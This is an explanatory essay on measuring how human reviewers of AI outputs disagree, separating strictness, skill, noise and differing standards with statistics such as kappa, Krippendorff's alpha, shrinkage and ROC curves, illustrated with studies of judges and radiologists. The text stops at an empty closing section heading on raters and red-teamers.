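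No model can correct for a complete split. If one panel marks only boys and another only girls, the scores can't show whether the girls did better or had more lenient judges. Linacre suggests switching a few judges between panels during marking. If the two groups were formed at random, an analyst can instead assume that they are equally good on average. *CQA-Eval* had such a split, with its six annotators working in two groups that each rated the answers to a different set of 50 questions. Because the questions were divided at random, the groups' averages are still roughly comparable, but nobody can tell how often annotators from different groups would have disagreed.

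Extra ratings therefore help most when they connect different reviewers through shared cases. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) studied scores that 15 raters gave to news summaries for OpenAI's research. Many summaries had only one rater, but 371 had at least two, and most raters scored all the summaries of each article they worked on. This overlap was enough to estimate how strict each rater was.

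### A plan for 20 reviewers and 2,000 cases

Suppose the 2,000 cases fall into four groups of 500, one for each combination of two case types and two fortnights. Each reviewer draws 25 cases from each group, which makes 100 first reviews per person. The team then picks 50 cases from each group at random for a second review. This brings the total to 2,200 reviews, or 110 per person. At five minutes a review, the second reviews add about 17 hours of work.

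Twenty reviewers form 190 pairs, so the 200 double-reviewed cases are enough for every pair to share at least one. If paired reviewers disagree on 40 of these cases, the disagreement rate is 20%, and the true rate for the pool plausibly lies between about 15% and 26%. That range is narrow enough to show whether the pool has a serious problem.

The plan gives much less precise estimates for individual reviewers. If the pool flags 15% of cases overall, each person's flag rate on 100 cases has a margin of error of about 7 points. Even 20 equally strict reviewers would typically show a gap of about 13 points between the highest and lowest rates, so an analyst has to subtract this chance spread before estimating how much reviewers differ. Each reviewer also takes part in only 20 double reviews. With a disagreement rate of 20%, a typical reviewer could disagree with colleagues anywhere from one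 to seven times. Any two reviewers share only one case, which is far too little to judge how often that pair disagrees.

Instead of the 200 double reviews, the team could have all 20 reviewers judge the same ten cases, which would take about as many extra reviews (190). DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, found that when most work gets a single rating, a common set that everyone rates gives the most precise estimates of how strict each rater is. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* recommends a large common set that covers the full range of scores.

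Spreading the second reviews over 200 cases is better for this plan. Random assignment already makes the reviewers' caseloads comparable, and ten cases are too few to represent 2,000. If reviewers would disagree on 15% of the 2,000 cases, a random ten would include none of those cases about one time in five. A common set is more useful when assignment can't be random, such as when only senior staff decide severe incidents.

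The 2,200 reviews don't show which reviewers are right. Giving every reviewer the same ten cases seeded with known problems would bring the total to 2,400 reviews. This could identify a reviewer who misses most of the problems, but ten cases are too few to separate one who catches 80% from one who catches 90%. The plan also can't show how often reviewers would reverse their own decisions, because no one sees the same case twice. Having each reviewer repeat five old cases a few weeks later would add another 100 reviews and give a first estimate of how often this happens across the pool.

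## Estimating how far reviewers differ

Suppose 20 reviewers each judged 100 randomly assigned cases. On average they flagged 20%, and the standard deviation of their flag rates is 6 percentage points. That spread overstates how much the reviewers differ, because some happened to draw more bad cases than others.

### Subtracting the part due to chance

For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) that chance alone produces in a flag rate is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the flag rate and n is the number of cases. With a flag rate of 20% and 100 cases, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 / 100 = 0.0016, so the standard deviation is 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

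A reviewer's luck in the draw has nothing to do with how strict they are, so the two sources of variance add up, and an analyst can subtract one from the total:

- observed variance: 6² = 36
- variance due to chance: 4² = 16
- real variance between reviewers: 36 − 16 = 20

The square root of 20 is about 4.5, so the reviewers' true flag rates have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, not 6.

If each reviewer had only 25 cases, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 8 points, and the same subtraction would give a negative result. The data would then show no more variation than chance would produce, but the reviewers could still differ in strictness.

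The differences in the example are real, because twenty equally strict reviewers would show a spread of 6 points or more by chance well under 1% of the time. But 20 reviewers are too few to estimate the spread precisely. If true flag rates follow a bell curve, their standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 8 points.

The calculation also assumes that all reviewers drew from the same mix of cases. If the mix differs, the analyst can use what Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call relative leniency, which in its simplest form is a patent examiner's grant rate minus that of the examiner's art unit. If similar cases arrive in batches, reviewers' rates vary more by chance than the formula assumes, so the calculation subtracts too little chance variation.

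### Adjusting one reviewer's rate

One of the 20 reviewers flagged 32%. That reviewer is probably strict, but chance probably also raised the figure, since chance contributes to extreme results. The best estimate of the reviewer's true rate is therefore between 32% and the average of 20%, an adjustment statisticians call *shrinkage*. The weight on the reviewer's own result is the real variance divided by the observed variance, 20/36 or about 0.56. The reviewer was 12 points above average, and 0.56 × 12 is about 7, so the adjusted rate is about 27%. The true rate could still plausibly be from 21% to 33%.

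*Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics* (Walters, 2024) sets out the procedure in three steps: estimate a rate and its margin of error for each person or institution, use all the estimates to work out how much the true rates vary, then shrink each estimate toward the average. In the example, shrinking cuts the average squared error of the 20 estimates by about 44%. Shrinking reduces error on average even if the true rates don't follow a bell curve, as long as there are at least three reviewers and their estimated rates are equally precise.

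Shrunk rates vary too little to describe how far reviewers differ. Hull and Kolesár (2026) show this in *Shrink Responsibly* with estimates of elementary schools' effects on test scores in a North Carolina district. The raw estimates had a standard deviation of 0.121 and the shrunk ones 0.097, while the corrected estimate for the schools' real differences was 0.109. For the 20 reviewers, the raw standard deviation is 6 points, the shrunk one is 3.3, and the corrected one, which is the figure to report, is 4.5.

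Shrinkage is also least accurate for reviewers far from the average, who may be the ones an organisation cares about most. Hull and Kolesár calculate how far from average a reviewer must be before the shrunk estimate is less accurate than the raw one. In the example, the limit is about 7.5 percentage points, so the raw estimate is more accurate for anyone whose true rate is below 12.5% or above 27.5%. If true rates follow a bell curve, that would be about two of the 20 reviewers. Before retraining or removing the reviewer who flagged 32%, a manager would do better to give that person more randomly assigned cases than to rely on either estimate.

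The standard formula also relies on the weak assumption that strictness is unrelated to caseload. Hull and Kolesár give the example of a good school that attracts more students, which makes its estimate more precise. Among people reviewing AI, fast workers may judge more cases and flag a smaller share of them. The formula would then pull the estimates for slower, stricter reviewers too far towards the average.

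### What flag rates leave open

Reviewers' flag rates give only a range for how often they disagree. For example, two people who each flag 20 of the same 100 cases could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 40 of them.

Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* gives the general rule for finding the range of possible disagreement between two judges from how often each rules a given way. The lowest possible disagreement rate is the difference between the two judges' rates. The highest is the sum of their rates or, if that sum exceeds 100%, 200% minus the sum.

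US Supreme Court justices vote on the same cases, so how often they actually disagree can be compared with the range their overall voting rates allow. From 2000 to 2009, Clarence Thomas cast liberal votes 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. With those rates, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%, 8 percentage points above the minimum.

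For a whole pool, the minimum disagreement rate is the average gap between two reviewers' flag rates. With a real standard deviation of 4.5 points, that gap is about 5 points. An analyst who didn't remove chance variation would get nearly 7, and Fischman warns that small samples overstate the minimum in this way. The maximum for 20 reviewers who flag 20% of cases on average is about 34%, because three or more people can't all disagree with one another on a yes-or-no question. From the flag rates alone, we can conclude only that two reviewers drawn from this pool would disagree on between 5% and 34% of cases.

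Fischman applied the method to 2,593 asylum cases of Chinese applicants in New York's immigration court in 2003. One judge decided for the applicant 2% of the time and another 89%. Even with differences this large, the estimated disagreement rate could be anywhere from 28.8% to 51.7%.

The true figure equals the minimum only if all reviewers rank cases alike and differ solely in the threshold they apply. Economists call this assumption *monotonicity*. Fischman finds it implausible for judges. In *Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, Norris (2017) estimated that judges who approve the same share of claimants disagree about 13% of them. A later version of *Judicial Errors* tested monotonicity and rejected it. It estimated that judges disagree on at least 17% of appeals, 2.5 times the estimate from existing methods, although they approved only 14% on average.

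Norris could learn more about how judges differ than flag rates alone show, because these appeals have two stages. If two first-stage judges pass equal shares of cases but one judge's cases succeed less often at the second stage, the judges must have passed different cases. An AI company could make the same comparison if senior staff decide every case that first-line reviewers escalate.

Sorting cases by type also narrows the range of possible disagreement rates. Suppose two reviewers each flag 20% of a queue that is half medical answers and half code. Based on those overall rates alone, they could agree on every case. But if one flags 30% of the medical answers and 10% of the code, and the other does the reverse, they must disagree on at least 20% of cases.

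### Reviewing the same case twice

Double review measures disagreement directly. In the plan for 20 reviewers, 200 cases get a second, independent verdict, and the two verdicts differ in 40 of them, or 20%. If reviewers differed only in how strict they are, the rate would be about 5%, so most of the disagreement must have another source.

Some of the difference between reviewers may arise because the same reviewer can judge the same case differently on different occasions. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) explain that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count both this variation and stable differences in how reviewers judge particular cases as pattern noise. The two can be separated only by having reviewers judge the same case more than once.

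Suppose each of the 20 reviewers judges five old cases a second time and the verdict changes on 8 of the 100, a reversal rate of 8%. This variation from one occasion to the next accounts for 8 points of the 20% disagreement rate between different reviewers, and lasting differences between them account for the other 12. The 5-point average gap in strictness is too small to explain those 12 points, so the reviewers must also be strict about different kinds of case. The split is rough because the sample is small, and the true reversal rate could be anywhere from 4% to 15%.

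Having a reviewer judge the same case twice is informative only if they don't remember their first verdict. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reversed order. No repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point, though even one point can turn a pass into a fail if the cut-off falls between the two ratings. Different annotators agreed with each other much less, with a correlation of 0.445 on similarity of meaning, which suggests lasting differences between them.

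When reviewers score the same cases twice, their scores can also change because they have learned. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated with their own old scores at only 0.579 and 0.419, but the two annotators' new scores correlated with each other at 0.678. They had probably come to understand the task in a more similar way, since random changes of mood would not have brought their scores closer together. The low correlations therefore probably reflect learning as well as differences between occasions.

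Having reviewers judge the same case twice may also help check their effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses a scheme in which a company has annotators label some items twice and rewards consistency. In theory, this can reveal carelessness more precisely than comparing an annotator's labels with an expert's, because the two may differ in taste, but it would miss a reviewer who makes the same mistake every time.

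### Agreement statistics and what they hide

*Percentage agreement* is the share of double-reviewed cases on which the verdicts match, or 100% minus the disagreement rate. It is easy to understand, but it can look excellent when reviewers disagree about nearly everything that matters. Suppose two reviewers judge 10,000 responses and each flags 2%:

| | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 100 | 100 |
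| **A passes** | 100 | 9,700 |

They agree on 98% of responses. Yet when either of them flags a response, the other flags it only half the time.

*Cohen's kappa* takes account of the agreement that two people would reach by chance, given how often each of them flags:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers who each flagged a random 2% of cases would agree on 0.02² + 0.98², or 96.08%, of them. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

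Kappa's drawback is that it also depends on how common harmful responses are. Suppose two reviewers each flag 90% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently. If half the responses are harmful, their kappa is 0.72. If 2% are harmful, it falls to 0.23, even though the reviewers' error rates are the same and their percentage agreement rises from 86% to 90%. Kappas from queues with different shares of harmful responses are therefore not comparable.

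Percent agreement and kappa can diverge considerably in published results. Three raters judged search results for *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), a search system for engineering documents. Two of the pairs agreed on about 77% of items, but one had a kappa of 0.51 and the other 0.36. In *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents, one coding decision had 92.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.642, while another had lower agreement (89.8%) but a higher kappa (0.867).

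Kappa can be very low even when reviewers almost always agree, if nearly all their verdicts are the same. In *ragR* (2026), which presents a tool for assessing AI answers, two annotators checked whether the source text supported each of 30 statements. One accepted all 30 and the other accepted 29, which gives a kappa of 0. The paper therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one verdict dominates. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, accounts for skewed labels by also reporting how often all three of its raters agreed, which was 81%.

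Neither remedy suits safety review very well. For the two reviewers who share only half their flags, AC1 is about 0.98, which makes them look as consistent as percentage agreement does. The clearest figure to add is the share of one reviewer's flags that the other confirms, which is 50%.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were shuffled among the cases. For the same two reviewers it is also about 0.49. Alpha works with any number of reviewers, doesn't require everyone to judge every case, and on a graded scale can count a gap of three points as worse than a gap of one. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* used it for these reasons. But alpha gives one number for the whole pool, so it can't show whether everyone disagrees a little or one person disagrees a lot.

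The *intraclass correlation (ICC)* is the share of variation in ratings that comes from the cases rather than from the raters and error. Suppose the variance of scores on a five-point scale is 1.0, of which 0.6 comes from the cases, 0.1 from some raters being stricter overall, and 0.3 from everything else. The ICC is 0.60. Some researchers use a version that ignores overall strictness, which gives 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, so researchers have to say which version they used. If the same raters then judge more uniform cases, which contribute a variance of only 0.2, and the other variances stay the same, the ICC drops from 0.60 to 0.33. John Adams similarly explains in *The Reliability of Provider Profiling* (2009), a tutorial for the research organisation RAND, that a performance measure that reliably separates doctors in one group may fail in another where the doctors are more alike.

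### Agreeing on the order but not the level

With graded scores, two reviewers can rank cases identically while one scores every case lower. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) report nearly this pattern in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, where they compared an AI judge's scores with their own. The three researchers rated 150 chatbot responses for harm from 1 to 5, without seeing the judge's scores. For each pair of researchers, they then compared the pair's average with the judge's scores and with the third researcher's.

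The gap was clearest for 50 responses to people who were thinking of doing something harmful, such as smoking to stay thin:

| | Human rater | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm score | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Rank correlation with the other raters | 0.806 | 0.849 |
| Krippendorff's alpha with the other raters | 0.796 | 0.640 |

The judge ranked the responses at least as well as a person did, but scored them 0.8 points lower. Rank correlation doesn't reflect this gap because it uses only the order, while alpha also falls when the levels differ. Such a judge is good enough to track whether a model becomes more harmful during training, which is how Eshuijs and colleagues used it. It would be a poor choice for blocking every response that scores 3 or more, because it would let through many that people would block.

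The same data show that pooling sets of responses can make reviewers look more consistent. Alpha among the human raters was 0.807 for all 150 responses, but between 0.72 and 0.80 in each of the three sets of 50. Combining the sets widens the range of harmfulness among the responses, which raises alpha even if the raters are no more consistent.

For graded scores, *Generalizability theory* extends the ICC by splitting the variance into as many sources as the design allows, such as cases, reviewers, occasions and particular combinations of reviewer and case. An organisation can then predict what it would gain from averaging over several raters or repeating reviews. *Profiling quality of care* reports such a split for doctors who judged medical records. When there was strong evidence about the right treatment, true differences in quality made up much more of the variation than when the evidence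 was weak, and differences between reviewers or noise made up less.

The *many-facet Rasch model*, which underlies the plans for marking essays with partial overlap, estimates how strict each reviewer is and corrects the scores for it. In its simple form, the log-odds that a case gets a 4 rather than a 3 equal the quality of the case, minus the strictness of the reviewer, minus the difficulty of that step on the scale. This suits an organisation that must compare cases scored by different people. The simple model leaves out pattern differences, so generalizability theory is better for estimating how large they are.

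### When flags are rare

When the flag rate is around 1%, 100 cases are too few to estimate a reviewer's flag rate precisely. A reviewer whose true rate is 1% has a 37% chance of flagging none of them. A reviewer with no flags could easily have a true rate of 2%, and one with a single flag could have a true rate anywhere from almost 0% to more than 5%.

Adams's tutorial expresses this as reliability, the share of the variation in measured rates that reflects real differences. Healthcare Economist's *How do you measure whether a quality measure is reliable?* gives his formula for yes-or-no measures:

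reliability = real variance / (real variance + p(1 − p)/n)

For the 20 reviewers with an average flag rate of 20%, reliability is 20/36, or 0.56, the same as the weight in the shrinkage calculation. If the average rate were 1% and true rates had a standard deviation of half a percentage point, which is large for such a low average, reliability with 100 cases each would be only 0.20. Reaching 0.56 would take about 500 cases per reviewer. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a reviewer who flags 1% of cases and one who flags 2%, each would need about 2,300 cases.

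The bell curve also fits badly because it allows flag rates below zero. Adams recommends a beta-binomial model instead. It assumes that reviewers' true flag rates follow a flexible curve between 0% and 100%, and that each reviewer's count of flags varies by chance around what their true rate predicts.

Double review of randomly chosen cases also yields too few flags. Suppose a typical reviewer would flag 100 cases in a queue of 10,000. In a random sample of 200, the first and second reviews would each produce only about two flags. A team can get more flags from the same number of reviews by using an automated risk score to select cases before anyone reviews them. If 80 of the 100 cases are among the 1,000 with the highest scores, a random 200 of those 1,000 would include about 16. The team still has to double-review some low-risk cases and weight the results to match the full queue.

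### The figures to report

Agreement should be measured before reviewers discuss their differences, because discussion can remove disagreement that would have affected real outcomes. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that operate graphical interfaces, does this for 32 agent runs that two people annotated. It also discloses that the second reviewer had already seen summaries of earlier results. Reports should give the number of cases with every percentage. The two reviewers in *CUA-SWE* agreed on all 32 runs about whether the agent had looked at the relevant part of the interface, but that result is still compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 9%.

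For yes-or-no verdicts, a reader needs at least the following figures, shown here for the pool of 20:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Reviewers, cases and assignment | 20 reviewers, 100 cases each, random within groups |
| Average flag rate | 20% |
| Standard deviation of flag rates | 6 points observed, 4.5 after removing chance (plausibly 2 to 8) |
| Double-reviewed cases | 200: both flagged 20, one flagged 40, neither flagged 140 |
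| Disagreement rate | 20% (plausibly 15% to 26%) |
| Share of flags that the other reviewer confirmed | 50% |
| One chance-corrected statistic, by name | Krippendorff's alpha, 0.38 |
| Verdicts that changed when the same person repeated a case | 8 of 100 (plausibly 4% to 15%) |

The counts in the fourth row matter most, because readers can use them to calculate a different agreement statistic if they prefer one. For graded scores, the report should also give each reviewer's average score and a rank correlation, so that readers can distinguish reviewers who score higher or lower overall from reviewers who disagree about which cases are worse.

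## Telling strictness, skill and different standards apart

If two reviewers disagree on 20% of cases, one may be stricter, one may be worse at recognising harm, or they may have different ideas of what counts as harmful. An organisation can't decide how to respond from the disagreement rate alone, because the right response depends on the cause. Telling everyone to flag the same share of cases can help with differences in strictness, but it can worsen the effects of low skill and leave a dispute about standards unsettled.

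### An impression and a cut-off

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, split a decision into two steps. A reviewer first forms an impression of how likely a case is to be harmful, then flags it if that impression exceeds a cut-off. Skill is how closely the impressions follow the truth. The cut-off, which is low for a strict reviewer, reflects how much worse the reviewer thinks it is to miss harm than to raise a false alarm.

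Suppose three reviewers judge the same 1,000 model responses, of which 100 are harmful:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged, of 100 | 90 | 60 | 79 |
| Harmless responses flagged, of 900 | 110 | 140 | 45 |
| Flag rate | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| Hit rate (share of harmful responses flagged) | 90% | 60% | 79% |
| False-alarm rate (share of harmless responses flagged) | 12% | 16% | 5% |

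A and B have the same flag rate, but A is more skilled. B misses 40 harmful responses and A misses 10, so A flags 30 more of the harmful ones. B raises 30 more false alarms, so the two must disagree on at least 60 responses.

Each reviewer can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. A perfect reviewer would be in the top left corner, and reviewers who guess would lie on the diagonal. Reviewers who lower their cut-off flag more responses, both harmful and harmless, so they move up and to the right along a curve called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. More skilled reviewers have higher curves.

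If impressions follow bell curves, A and C are on the same ROC curve, so they are equally skilled and C is more lenient. B is on a lower curve, and would have to flag about 456 harmless responses to catch as many harmful ones as A does.

An organisation rarely knows the truth about every case, but it may learn about some of the harm that reviewers let through. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* explains how to compare two people who receive randomly assigned cases, using only their flag rates and misses. Someone who flags more cases than a colleague and also misses more harm must be less skilled, as B is compared with C. C flags 76 fewer responses than A and misses 11 more, which a higher cut-off can explain. A higher cut-off could not explain more than 76 extra misses, because flagging one fewer response can add at most one miss.

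### Radiologists who diagnosed more and missed more

Chan and colleagues used this approach to study how radiologists at US Veterans Health Administration hospitals diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. They started with about 5.5 million emergency department X-rays from 1999 to 2015 and analysed 4.66 million of them, read by 3,199 radiologists. The X-rays usually went to whoever was on call, so the researchers compared radiologists at the same location, adjusting for the hour, weekday and month.

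Pneumonia suits this kind of study because undiagnosed patients eventually develop clear symptoms, as SIEPR's *Missed diagnoses* points out. Chan and colleagues counted a miss when a patient left without a diagnosis and received one within the next ten days. They could not count false alarms directly, because once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether the patient had pneumonia.

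The radiologists varied widely in how often they diagnosed pneumonia and how often they missed it. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%. These figures exclude the third of X-rays that doctors had probably ordered for a reason other than suspected pneumonia, such as a broken rib.

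Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. The miss rate rose by about 0.29 percentage points for each additional point in the diagnosis rate. If the radiologists had been equally skilled, the miss rate would have fallen or stayed the same, because diagnosing one more patient may prevent a miss but can't cause one.

Sicker patients could produce the same pattern, since a radiologist who received more of them would have more pneumonia to find and to miss. In the full data, radiologists with high diagnosis rates did have patients at slightly higher risk. Chan and colleagues repeated the analysis in 44 of the 104 locations, where patients' ages were evenly spread across radiologists. The difference in risk nearly disappeared there, but the miss rate rose even more steeply, by 0.34 points for each point increase in the diagnosis rate. Uneven assignment is therefore unlikely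 to explain the result.

A better explanation is that less skilled radiologists know they may overlook pneumonia and lower their cut-off to compensate. The same would happen with A and B if both considered a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. Under the bell-curve assumption, if each used their best cut-off, A would flag 189 responses and miss 11 harmful ones, while B would flag 311 and miss 26. B would look stricter than A because B's impressions are less accurate, even though both weigh the two kinds of error the same way.

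To separate skill from strictness, Chan and colleagues fitted a model in which radiologists' impressions follow a bell curve. The correlation between a radiologist's impression and the patient's true condition averaged 0.85, where 1 is perfect, and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist treated a miss as 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, ranging from 5.6 to 7.9 across the same percentiles.

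If all the radiologists had average skill, diagnosis rates would vary 39% less and miss rates 78% less. If they kept their own skill but all weighed misses against false alarms in the same way, diagnosis rates would vary 29% less and miss rates about as much as before. These percentages depend on the bell-curve model, but the conclusion that skill differs doesn't, because it follows from the rise in misses alone.

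Skill may depend partly on effort. The more skilled radiologists were older on average, and chest X-rays made up a larger share of their work. They also spent longer on their reports, although they wrote shorter ones.

### Why equal flag rates can do harm

Suppose a manager notices that B flags 31% of responses and A only 19%, and tells B to flag 20%. B's false alarms fall from 237 to 140, but misses rise from 26 to 40. If one miss counts as much as nine false alarms, B's weighted error total rises from about 470 to 500. Training B to A's level would reduce it to about 200.

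Chan and colleagues simulated a similar policy by giving every radiologist the same cut-off, set where it would do the most good overall. Unnecessary diagnoses fell by about 3%, but missed cases, which matter more, rose by about 3%. The overall loss was 0.2% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis, with a margin of error that includes a small gain. The simulation is therefore better evidence that a uniform cut-off would achieve little than that it would do serious damage.

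Improving skill helped much more. Bringing the least skilled quarter of radiologists up to the 25th percentile closed about 6% of the gap to perfect diagnosis. Combining two radiologists' impressions closed at most 35%, because that figure assumes their errors are unrelated.

These results also assume that the average radiologist weighs misses against false alarms as society would. A common cut-off does better if reviewers' priorities differ greatly from the organisation's. For example, reviewers who earn a fixed fee per case may pass doubtful responses because flagging them requires a written explanation. Telling these reviewers to flag more would then correct a real problem, even if they differ in skill.

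### Whether reviewers rank cases alike

Monotonicity is the assumption that reviewers rank cases in the same order and differ only in their cut-offs. Unequal skill breaks this assumption. If A and B had ranked the 1,000 responses in the same order, they would have flagged the same 200. Monotonicity can also fail when reviewers are equally skilled, because they may misjudge different cases.

Studies that use differences in leniency to estimate the effects of a verdict usually rely on some form of this assumption, which can lead to badly wrong conclusions. In the radiology example, patients whose radiologist diagnosed pneumonia more often were more likely to return with untreated pneumonia. A standard analysis would wrongly conclude that being diagnosed and treated for pneumonia makes people more likely to come back with it.

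*Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2019) proposes a weaker condition called *average monotonicity*. For each case, the reviewers who would flag it must on average be at least as strict as those who would pass it. Suppose four reviewers with equal caseloads have flag rates of 10%, 15%, 25% and 30%, and only the second and fourth would flag a particular response. Ordinary monotonicity fails because the reviewer with a 25% rate passes a response that a more lenient colleague flags. Average monotonicity holds because the two who flag it have an average rate of 22.5%, while the other two average 17.5%. It would fail if only the most lenient reviewer flagged the response.

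Average monotonicity is enough for a leniency design to give a meaningful average effect. According to Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, this condition appears to hold for the patent examiners in their data. It fails for the radiologists, because the less skilled ones systematically diagnose more.

Frandsen and colleagues also developed a test of the usual assumptions, which they applied to decisions about pretrial release in Miami. If judges rank defendants alike and affect what happens later only through the decision to release, then the average outcome of a judge's cases should depend only on that judge's release rate. The test has two parts:

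- Judges with the same release rate should have the same average outcomes, apart from chance.
- Outcomes should not change too steeply with the release rate. If one judge releases 5 percentage points more defendants than another, the share who commit a new offence can't differ by more than 5 points.

A and B would fail the first part if the outcome were harm that reached users, because they have the same flag rate but A misses 10 harmful responses and B misses 40. However, judges can also fail because they affect outcomes in some other way, such as by setting stricter conditions for release, so a failed test doesn't prove that they rank cases differently.

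Courts where several judges vote on the same case allow a more direct check. Sigstad, in *Monotonicity among Judges*, counted how often a generally more lenient judge took the harsher side against a stricter colleague. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026) summarises the results, which cover more than 2,900 cases from five legal settings in Norway, Brazil and the US. Three of the courts had these rates among cases on which judges disagreed:

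| Court | Cases | Monotonicity violated | Average monotonicity violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo Appeal Court | 1,306 | 35% | 11% |
| US Supreme Court | 1,516 | 42% | 4% |
| Brazilian Superior Court | 76 | 49% | 9% |

The violations cause little bias in estimates of a verdict's effect, because most of them cancel out. Suppose prison raised the chance of losing a job by 30 percentage points in most cases, and by 60 in cases that violate the average version. With São Paulo's rate of violations, the standard method would give about 27 points instead of 30.

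Comparing reviewers' overall rates can understate how much outcomes depend on the reviewer, because disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel out. Two São Paulo judges, Coelho and Castro, decided 59 cases together. Coelho was stricter in 14% of them and Castro in 3%. Their overall rates of siding with the prosecution therefore differ by only about 10 points, although they disagreed in 17% of cases.

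Sigstad's percentages may not carry over to reviewers who work alone, because judges on a panel influence one another. São Paulo judges' first votes imply that two of them would disagree in at least 7% of cases, but pairs on the same panel disagreed in only 0.6%. Nobody knows whether the disagreements that disappeared were the same kind as those that remained.

Passing the usual tests also doesn't rule out violations. When Sigstad treated the judges' votes as if each came from a separate, randomly assigned case, the standard tests failed to detect the violations, including Frandsen and colleagues' when applied to one panel at a time. The radiologist data, where only missed diagnoses revealed the problem, also passed a common test because radiologists who diagnosed more did so among both older and younger patients and both by day and by night.

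Chan and colleagues expect trouble where decisions require expertise, people differ in that expertise, and one type of error is much worse than the other. Much of AI safety review meets all three conditions. For example, reviewers need to know chemistry to judge whether instructions for a chemical synthesis would work, and passing a working recipe is worse than blocking a useless one.

### When reviewers apply different standards

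So far, each response has been either harmful or harmless, and skill has meant telling the two apart. But some responses have no agreed correct verdict. One reviewer may flag any answer that gives the lethal dose of a common painkiller, because a suicidal user might read it. Another may pass the same answer because nurses and parents need the information. Both understand the answer, but they apply different standards. Experts can differ this way too, as psychiatrists do when they rate chatbots' answers about mental health.

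Scoring reviewers against an answer key can make different standards look like low skill. Suppose two reviewers each apply their own rule perfectly, each flags 100 of 1,000 responses, and they have 60 flags in common. If either one writes the answer key, the other has a hit rate of only 60% and raises 40 false alarms. These scores don't measure skill until the organisation has decided which rule it wants.

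Three signs suggest that a reviewer is applying a different standard rather than making mistakes. None is conclusive alone.

A reviewer who applies a clear rule should be self-consistent, reaching the same verdict if the case comes back a few weeks later. If B's errors instead came from fresh inattention each time, and B were equally likely to misjudge every harmful response and equally likely to misjudge every harmless one, B would reverse about 28% of verdicts on a second look. A low reversal rate rules out that kind of carelessness, but not a lasting gap in knowledge, because a reviewer who can't read code may approve the same dangerous script every time.

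A reviewer who is applying a different standard should be able to state it as a rule. People can invent a reason for almost any verdict afterwards, so the rule also needs to predict new verdicts. A team could ask the reviewer to write the rule down, have a colleague apply it to 50 new cases, and compare the results with the reviewer's own verdicts. If nearly all of them match, the rule describes how the reviewer decides. If they match no better than the colleague's usual verdicts would, the reviewer is probably going by something else.

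Discussing a case can show whether reviewers disagree because one missed something or because they apply different standards. A reviewer who overlooked a dangerous step in a set of instructions will usually change the verdict when a colleague points it out, but one with a different standard will accept that the step is there and still think the response should pass. It helps if both reviewers first agree in writing on what the response contains, because any remaining disagreement is then about the standard.

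Discussion can also change verdicts without correcting a mistake. In São Paulo, when one of a judge's colleagues on the panel was 10 percentage points stricter, the judge became 3.5 points more likely to side with the prosecution. Reviewers should therefore give their final verdicts privately, so that a junior reviewer who defers to a senior one doesn't appear to have admitted a mistake.

One reviewer can have a low cut-off, weak knowledge of medicine and an unusual view of political content all at once. The following patterns are therefore best checked separately for each type of case, after making sure that reviewers received comparable cases:

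| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Fitting remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer catches more harm but also raises more false alarms | Different cut-offs | Agree on how many false alarms are worth one avoided miss |
| One reviewer flags as much as a colleague, or more, and still misses more harm | Lower skill | Training, more time or a second reviewer, but no target flag rate |
| A reviewer often reverses their own verdicts | Inattention, fatigue or real uncertainty about close cases | A lighter workload, or a second reviewer for close cases |
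| A reviewer makes the same errors repeatedly and corrects them once a colleague explains the facts | A gap in knowledge | Training on that subject, or sending those cases to a specialist |
| Reviewers are self-consistent, can state their rules and still disagree once they agree on the facts | Different standards | A decision by the organisation on which rule applies, before anyone scores skill |

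## What has been measured among raters and red-teamers

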